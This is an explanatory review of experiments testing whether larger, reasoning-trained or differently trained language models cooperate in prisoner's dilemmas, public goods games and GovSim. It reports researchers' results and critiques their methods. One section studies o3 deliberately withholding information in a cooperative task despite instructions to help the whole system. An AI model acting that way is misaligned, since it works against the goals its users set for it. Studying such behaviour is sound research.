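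The rules are also unusual. A player wins only by defecting against an opponent who cooperates, and mutual defection brings the longest prison sentence. If cooperating with a defector is no worse than mutual defection, the game isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to defect too. Larger models might then defect less because they understand the payoffs better.

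Prisoner's dilemmas with tighter controls show no steady trend with size. In tests without reasoning in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion both cooperated 100% of the time, so the larger model could not cooperate more. GPT-OSS-20B, which lies between them in size, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25% when it saw 80. Bin Tareaf found that the direction of the size effect differed even between model families from the same laboratory. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) attributes more of the variation in cooperation to the provider than to size.

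### GovSim

The idea that stronger models cooperate better was already popular before these studies, largely because of GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known scenario, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if less than 5 tons remain, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months.

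If five agents each catch 10 tons of fish a month from a lake that holds 100 tons, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 each time, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons in total.

The other two scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, for a total of 15 runs per model. These are some of the results.

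| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 0% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.0 |

Only the most capable models of the time ever succeeded, and even GPT-4o failed in seven of its 15 runs. The evidence on size is limited. The three best models have no published parameter counts, and the large differences between GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are between releases rather than between known sizes. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, only the top tier, Opus, ever kept the resource going for the full year. Of the two open families, Qwen did somewhat better at 110 billion parameters than at 72 billion, but both Llama 3 models emptied the resource in the first month, although one is nearly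 nine times the size of the other.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment, using only the fishery and three runs per setup. They again found that large models could sustain the fish stock while small ones failed without help. Among the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, was one of the best, along with GPT-4o, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did poorly. When they mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in one group, DeepSeek-V3 could influence GPT-4o-mini to behave more like it. A model's catch in GovSim therefore depends partly on which other models are in its group, an effect the original experiment could not show because all five agents used the same model.

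Later researchers have mostly changed the rules of the simulation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to fish, and proposes a version in which one agent may seize whatever is left. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), letting agents write their own rules raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five agents, so agents that can manage a healthy lake together may not cope when there isn't enough for everyone.

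### Why size might help

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catch. They tested this with four sets of 150 problems based on the simulation. Models that scored higher survived longer. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch without a group accounted for 92% of the differences in survival time between models, and scores on calculating the sustainable limit while predicting what the others would do accounted for 82%.

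These correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it, because GPT-4o differs from Llama 3 8B in many ways, and almost any test that ranks strong models above weak ones would correlate with survival. The researchers' second test is more convincing because it changes one thing while keeping the model the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the correct limit on each agent's catch and said the fish would decline if everyone exceeded it. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Groups given this sentence survived four months longer on average.

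The sentence gave the models the result of a calculation they would otherwise have had to do themselves. If they had already understood the consequences and not cared, it should have made little difference. But it may also have hinted at how much each agent ought to take, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of foreseeing the consequences from the effect of following an instruction.

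Conversation also mattered, as the four best models overfished 22% more without the monthly discussion. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when it decided alone. Stronger models may differ from weaker ones partly in their ability to negotiate a limit and keep to it. But their agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of successful runs fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

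Foresight can't explain Kumar and colleagues' results in the same way. A GovSim agent that plans ahead has a selfish reason to hold back, because doing so leaves fish to catch next month. In the Common-Pool Resource game, the experimenter pays out the remaining tokens at the end of the round, so a player who holds back loses 0.7 points per token and can only hope that the others hold back too. Mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the results either, since a model's score on the mathematics test had no clear effect on cooperation when the regression included size.

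Another explanation is that larger models absorb more of the norms of fairness and sharing in their training text. This would explain restraint that doesn't benefit the model, but none of these studies tests it. A test would need a game in which those norms conflict with self-interest and later rounds can't affect the choice, such as a single-round game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran such games with recent models, which consistently defected whether or not they reasoned first. If larger models absorb cooperative norms, those norms were not strong enough to make these models cooperate.

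## The view that more capable models defect more

The one-shot games run by Tewolde and colleagues are part of the evidence that conflicts with the results on model size. Several teams have compared ordinary models with reasoning models, and most found that the reasoning models contribute less. Some researchers conclude that making models more capable does not make them more cooperative, and may make them less so.

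### Four pairs of models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models that answer directly with four reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Each model played a single round of each game 100 times.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Each ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Giving therefore always leaves a player with 100 fewer points than keeping. In their public goods game, four players decide whether to put 100 points into a pool that doubles the points and splits them equally, so a player who contributes ends with 50 fewer points than by keeping them. They also ran a dictator game, in which one player divides 100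 points with a partner who has no say.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative choices | Public goods, cooperative choices | Dictator game, average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

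OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated rarely, so R1 had little room to cooperate less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation barely changed with extended thinking in the first two games. The Claude result matters because it compares the same model with extended thinking on and off. Li and Shirado assume that the models in the other pairs share training data and methods because they were released close together, but outsiders can't check how else GPT-4o and o1 differ.

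### Making GPT-4o reason

Li and Shirado also tested the effect of reasoning within one model. They had GPT-4o play the public goods game again, but required it to write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Without the steps, its cooperation rate was 96%. The rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and did not recover with more. With 15 steps, it was 33%.

In a second test, they let GPT-4o answer, then asked it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This reduced cooperation by 58%.

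These tests are better evidence of causation than the comparison with o1 because GPT-4o's training and size stay the same. They show that writing out reasoning can turn a cooperative model into one that mostly defects, but it is less clear what the reasoning contributed. In one five-step example, GPT-4o compared the consequences of both options, then ended by considering uncertainty and making sure its choice served its own interest. The prompt had described the rules without giving the model a goal, so GPT-4o adopted a selfish one while reasoning.

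The reflection test has another weakness. A request to think again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, and since GPT-4o nearly always cooperated first, the only other answer was to defect. Repeating the test with a model that usually defects would show whether reflection leads models to defect or just to change their answers. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect when they asked models to write out their reasoning, so the result may also depend on the prompt or the game.

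### Repeated games in groups

Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in all five possible mixtures, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mixture 100 times. To avoid defection near the end, they didn't tell the models in advance how many rounds there would be, or even that there would be more than one. After each round, the models learned what the others had done and that they would play again with the same group.

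Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. These figures seem to be how much more the whole group earned than if every player had kept all their points, since ten rounds of full cooperation would add 4,000 points. If so, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 19%, which matches o1's cooperation rate of about 20%.

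In mixed groups, the models became more alike. GPT-4o contributed less over time, while o1 contributed more than it did among its own copies. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, or benefiting from the pool without contributing to it. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

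So whether o1 defects depends partly on what others do. It also cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points, and the researchers gave players minimal resources in the repeated game to keep this effect out. The o1 groups' low cooperation therefore partly reflects the chosen stakes.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar pattern in a longer game, with groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses between two institutions, each with its own common pool. The experimenter multiplies the contributions to each pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among that institution's members. One institution also allows sanctions. Its members can spend a token to give another member one token or take three from them.

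| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Choices that were free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Choices of the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
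| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The four models without reasoning training all sustained their contributions. Llama 3.3 contributed slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment that the game is based on. People enforced contributions mostly through punishment, whereas these models mainly used rewards.

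The reasoning models contributed less, but only some of them were free-riders. Contributions by o1-mini declined until cooperation collapsed. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing roughly half its tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a fixed rule than a calculation. At high effort, its contributions rose and fell, as did o1-preview's.

The three o3-mini reasoning-effort settings are the closest this experiment comes to varying the amount of reasoning within a model, and the average contribution rose with effort. This is weak evidence that reasoning increases cooperation, because the high setting had only one run, but it counts against the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

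DeepSeek-V3's behavior also depended heavily on the game. It never free-rode here, but it cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single-round public goods trials.

### Why better reasoning might lead to defection

The payoffs could explain these results. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the dominant action, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. A player that wants as many points as possible will defect once it understands this. Models that reason better are more likely to understand it, so they should defect more.

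This assumes that the model is trying to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to do so, but Li and Shirado did not, and Li and Shirado's other games suggest that the reasoning models were not simply maximising points. In the dictator game, giving nothing obviously earns the most, yet o1 gave away 42% of its points on average and gave nothing in only 16% of trials.

In another game, which tests punishment, the model sees a player take points from somebody else and can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender. It gains nothing by doing so. o1 punished less often than GPT-4o (59% against 98%), which fits the argument. But DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, punished the offender in all 100 trials, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 (95%). Reasoning training therefore did not make R1 selfish in every game.

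The argument also depends on defecting being dominant, which is true in a single round or a known last round but not when the game may continue, as the grim-trigger examples showed. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player earns 200 points a round while everyone contributes, 250 in the round when it alone free-rides, and 100 a round if the others then stop contributing. By the same formula, contributing is the better choice when the probability of another round is at least (250 − 200) / (250 − 100), or one third.

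The sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* change the calculation in a similar way. If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. The other six can wipe out that gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider. An agent that reasoned well and expected this punishment would contribute. When o1-mini free-rode in the institution without sanctions, its explanation was that nothing there enforced cooperation. That is a sound reason to free-ride, but it also suggests why a group might do better in the sanctioning institution, which o1-mini seldom chose.

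### The same models in one-shot and repeated games

Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models in situations where defecting is the dominant strategy and in situations where cooperating can benefit a player. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other games against one another.

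In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o consistently defected. Even Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected, so the wide gap that Li and Shirado had found between reasoning and other models did not appear. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but less in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. In some examples, GPT-4o recognised the dominant action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable, so its cooperation was not always generous.

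Another game, the traveler's dilemma, tests a longer chain of reasoning. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Against a price of $5, naming $4 earns $6 instead of $5. But if each seller expects the other to name $4, naming $3 is better, and if each expects $3, naming $2 is better. This resembles backward induction because each step assumes the other player has taken the one before. The models earned an average of $2.19, close to the $2 that this reasoning leads to and far below the $5 they could have earned by cooperating. They may have worked through the steps or known the answer from their training data, but their choices fit the argument that capable models follow this kind of reasoning to mutual defection.

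The researchers then changed the games in ways that make cooperation possible for selfish players:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round.
- With reputation, players change partners each round but see the new partner's past behaviour. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator can, for example, cooperate if everybody has delegated the choice and defect otherwise.
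- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2 points turns cooperation into the dominant action.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The researchers report the figures for all four games on this scale, and the other two columns show their average payoffs converted to it.

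| Rule added to the game | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The prisoner's dilemma results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency for capable models to defect. The same models that almost never cooperated otherwise achieved more than three-quarters of the possible gain when the game could continue. With these payoffs, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least 0.5. At 0.8, a player facing grim trigger can expect 10 points from always cooperating and 7 from always defecting. A good reasoner that wants points therefore has grounds to cooperate.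 The most common reasons the models gave under these rules were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium.

The results for repetition hardly changed when the researchers varied the probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Theory doesn't predict a sharp change either, because all these values are above 0.5, so we can't tell from this whether the models took the probability into account.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. This favoured defection in single rounds, where the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, but cooperation with repetition, where it rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The averages changed because successful models became more common, not because any model learned. With repetition, the successful models were ones that did well with one another. Against the final population, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning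 scored 0.97, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Qwen3 0.62.

Repetition helped much less in the public goods game, which may partly explain why o1 and o1-mini did so badly in repeated groups. A player who stops cooperating in a two-player game punishes only the defector, whereas withholding a contribution in a group hurts everyone, including those who contributed. A model that expects the rest of its group to free-ride also has no reason to contribute alone. The earlier reasoning models may also have been worse at recognising when cooperation would benefit them, but no study has tested o1 and the newer models under the same repeated rules.

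The weak results for reputation don't fit a simple link between reasoning and cooperation either. In theory, each of these four kinds of rules can support full cooperation, but giving the models more information about past partners made them cooperate less. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* offers one explanation, "strategic legibility", which is how easily a model can see what a rule changes and use that to decide well. A contract changes the payoffs directly, while under a reputation system the model has to work out how its current choice will affect future partners.

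### When helping is free

All the experiments so far involve some conflict between a player's own interest and the group's. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that conflict. Ten agents running the same model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others.

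The researchers set the optimum at about 204 tasks, the number completed by a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately. In the most striking case behind the paper's title, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that optimum, while o3-mini, the cheaper and weaker model, reached 50%.

Agents could perform poorly because they withhold information, or because they fail to request it or submit their work. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer them, which was meant to isolate willingness to help. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to request information and submit tasks, which isolated competence.

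| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (willingness) | Answers automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

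OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini can both do the work when others answer their requests. In the condition that isolates willingness to help, their results are close, at 15.2% for o3 and 17.2% for o3-mini. The large difference between them in the normal game is therefore poor evidence that the stronger model is less willing to help.

However, this condition may not measure willingness alone. Automatic requests should make the game easier, yet o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%, possibly because the system produced more requests than the agents could handle. With automatic requests, o3-mini still answered 77% of requests truthfully, and o3 answered 62%. A task needs all four pieces, so even moderate withholding can stall a lot of work.

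The two models' written thoughts also differed. The researchers searched them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such language in 39.3% of o3's thoughts but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. Some of o3's thoughts describe a piece of information as a bargaining chip, although the game has no market. So o3's failure to share looks at least partly deliberate, while o3-mini's may have another cause. When the researchers paid agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, while o3-mini's rose by only a fifth.

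Withholding earned o3 nothing and worked against the goal in its instructions, so better reasoning can't explain it the way it explains defection in a prisoner's dilemma. It seems more likely that o3 treated the task as a negotiation, a habit that might help in other settings but was a mistake here.

Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance in the normal game and capability, measured by ratings on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16, P = 0.71). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. Performance also depends on both willingness and competence. Still, stronger models don't always help less, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three conditions. The developer seems to matter more than capability. In the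 condition meant to isolate willingness, the four OpenAI models scored between 15% and 30%, while the other four scored between 71% and 99%.

The evidence for "more capable, less cooperative" supports only a narrower claim, that a highly capable model can fail to help even when it is instructed to and would lose nothing by doing so.

### Reasoning training is not model size

Much of the evidence in this section compares models with and without reasoning training, so it is of little use for judging the effect of model size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and o1. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the model that free-rode most was o1-mini, from a cheap tier, so the result can't be a simple effect of scale. In Kumar and colleagues' games, larger models came closer to the optimum, while "thinking" variants did not clearly differ from the rest. A larger model could therefore cooperate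 more than a smaller one, while a reasoning model cooperates less than both.

Defenders of the view can reply that reasoning training is now one of the main ways developers make models more capable, so users will face its effects whatever the parameter count. This is a good argument about how more capable models will behave, but it doesn't support any claim about size. It also applies only where reasoning training reduces cooperation, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77 points a round both with and without reasoning.

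Those researchers speculate that switching reasoning off may no longer make much difference because developers now train all modern models on text that earlier reasoning models produced. A model could have learned from that text to defect in one-shot games, even when it answers without reasoning first. To test this, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in whether their training included such text, using the same prompts in one-shot and repeated games.

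## The view that training matters more than size

In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing task, OpenAI's models helped less than the others, whatever their tier. Some researchers conclude from results like this that a model's cooperation depends more on how its developer trained it than on its size or capability.

The broadest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a preprint by Felipe Affonso. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Each prompt used neutral letters for the options, stated the number of rounds and included the full history. Ten games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The rest cover coordination, competition, trust, bargaining, fairness, risk and multi-step reasoning.

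Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination, with rates from 62% to 85%, and in competitiveness, with index scores from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso attributes this pattern to developers all training on similar text, which teaches every model to reason about games, and then separately training their models to behave well. If that second stage determines how much a model cooperates, its developer should predict its cooperation better than its size does.

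These averages cover all ten games, including some odd cases, though a figure in the preprint labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 7 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5, more than they would get by always cooperating. In another game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is only worth visiting if fewer than 60% of them go, and neither choice is clearly the cooperative one.

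### Does the developer predict cooperation best?

Affonso states that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation, and cites a supplementary table. That table lists only averages by developer and doesn't cover the other three predictors. Some of its averages also differ from those calculated from the published rates for individual models.

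| Developer | Models | Average in Affonso's table | Average of the models' published rates | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | 60.2% | 39.3% and 71.5% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 49.4% | – |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | – |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 31.0% and 36.6% |
| Google | 6 | 32.2% | 35.3% | 8.3% and 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 1.5% and 53.7% |
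| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 19.9% | – |

The published rates allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Sorting the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates, but sorting them at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, partly because a group with a single model fits perfectly. Sorting them into two groups, the nine models Affonso treats as frontier models and the 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for 36%, compared with 4% by chance. After allowing for chance, this crude measure of tier predicts cooperation at least as well as the developer does.

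### Tiers and opponents

Cooperation differed widely between model tiers at two of the developers. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheap model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, or 39.3% with reasoning switched on, while the four higher-tier Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. At OpenAI, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and the full-sized GPT-5.4 48.4%. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text, so part of this preprint supports the view that size matters.

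However, the frontier models and the cheaper ones faced different sets of opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating, and met each one once per game. The cheaper models played against these strategies, but also against each other and copies of themselves, and several of these opponents, including GPT-5 Nano, hardly ever cooperated.

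A second set of figures shows how much this matters. For each model, Affonso counted how often it cooperated right after the opponent cooperated and right after the opponent defected. The number of rounds in each category also shows how often the opponents cooperated.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Opponent had just cooperated (share of rounds) | Cooperated after opponent cooperated | Cooperated after opponent defected |
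|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 50% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 66% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 32% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 56% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 62% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 27% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 37% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Opus met cooperation in 72% of these rounds and Haiku in 50%. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded to it as it actually did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51%, against 68% for Opus. If Opus had instead met as little cooperation as Haiku, its rate would have been about 49%, against 37% for Haiku. Matching the opponents in this way reduces the gap from 32 percentage points to between 12 and 17. This is only an approximation, since a model may react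 to more than the last move, and Opus prompted some of the cooperation it met by cooperating first. But it suggests that a substantial part of the difference between the Claude tiers comes from their opponents.

The difference between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4 is more robust. When an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 10.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 64.8%, a gap that no mix of opponents could close. Still, the two models differ in release as well as tier, and GPT-5.3, which Affonso also tested as a frontier model, cooperated only 23.0% of the time.

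All 25 models played the fixed strategies, so comparing them only on those games would be fairer. Affonso plots this comparison for the standard prisoner's dilemma, but the published cooperation tables combine results against all opponents.

### Reciprocators and grudge-holders

Affonso also uses the two conditional rates to sort models into types. "Strict reciprocators", such as the Claude models, usually cooperate with an opponent that has just cooperated and rarely with one that has just defected. "Grudge-holders", which include Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, do the same but forgive less than 3% of the time. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mostly defect either way. Most of the remaining models reciprocate more weakly. The exception is Meta's Llama 3.3, which cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

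The types show that models with similar cooperation rates can behave differently. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.4 both cooperated about half the time, but GPT-4o Mini was nearly four times as likely to cooperate straight after a defection.

The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is less meaningful. Affonso likens reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger, but both strategies defect in the round after a defection and differ only once the opponent returns to cooperating. A forgiveness rate measured in the round after a defection can't separate them. The definitions also overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of the time, which fits the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

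### Generations within one tier

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across generations of Google models. The OpenAI rate fell 33-fold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. But "nano" is a cheaper tier than "mini", so these two models differ in tier as well as generation. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by the preprint's own figures, defections would rise from 50% to 94%, slightly less than double.

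The cheaper models allow better comparisons because they shared one experimental design. Each row below compares models from the same developer that, judging by their names, differ in only one way.

| What changes | Models compared | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% → 38.5% → 6.3% |
| Generation | GPT-4.1 Nano → GPT-5 Nano | 15.1% → 1.5% |
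| Generation | Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% → 56.8% |
| Tier | GPT-4.1 Nano → GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.1% → 38.5% |
| Tier | GPT-5 Nano → GPT-5 Mini | 1.5% → 6.3% |
| Reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5, off → on | 39.8% → 39.3% |
| Reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 28.5% → 26.5% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% |

Across generations, cooperation fell eightfold in the GPT Mini models and rose nearly sevenfold in the Gemini Flash models. The same pattern appears in rounds where the opponent had just cooperated, with cooperation falling from 67% to 63% to 11% across the Mini models and rising from 13% to 54% to 84% across the Flash models. Differences in how often opponents cooperated therefore don't explain the pattern.

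In both OpenAI pairs, the higher tier cooperated more, as the size view predicts. Reasoning made little difference in any of the three pairs, whereas Li and Shirado found that it sharply reduced cooperation in single-round games.

Even this group is not perfectly matched. The number of cooperation trials ranges from 262 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the design gives every model the same number. Some models must therefore have missed games or opponents that others had.

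The frontier models don't follow the same trends. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperated 35.7% of the time. OpenAI's rate fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Only Anthropic's rates were steady, with Sonnet and Opus each changing by less than two points between versions 4.5 and 4.6. These figures come from 56 to 90 trials per model, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Google's.

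These results weaken the claim that the developer is the main influence. Among the older cheap models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated six times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas among the newer ones, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini. Something other than the tier changes with each release, and training is the obvious candidate. But no outsider knows whether GPT-5 Mini is the same size as GPT-4o Mini, so these comparisons can't rule out size.

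### Open models of known size

Bin Tareaf avoids this problem by using twelve open-weight models, seven of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. In each game, every agent ran the same model. Eleven of the models played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times each, and the other, a reasoning model, played it 11 times. For the public goods game, the table gives the share of the endowment that the agents contributed.

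| Model | Parameters | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
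| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Size has no consistent effect here. Among the Qwen3 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma jumps from 0 to 100% between 4 and 8 billion parameters and then dips, while final contributions fall from the full amount to zero. In the Qwen2.5 series, contributions rise with size instead.

At 7 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while its successor, Qwen2.5, cooperated in all of them. Since the two models are the same size, the difference must come from something else Alibaba changed, such as the training text, the later training or the model's design. However, final contributions to the public good fell from 89% with Qwen1.5 to 48% with Qwen2.5, so the newer model was not more cooperative in general.

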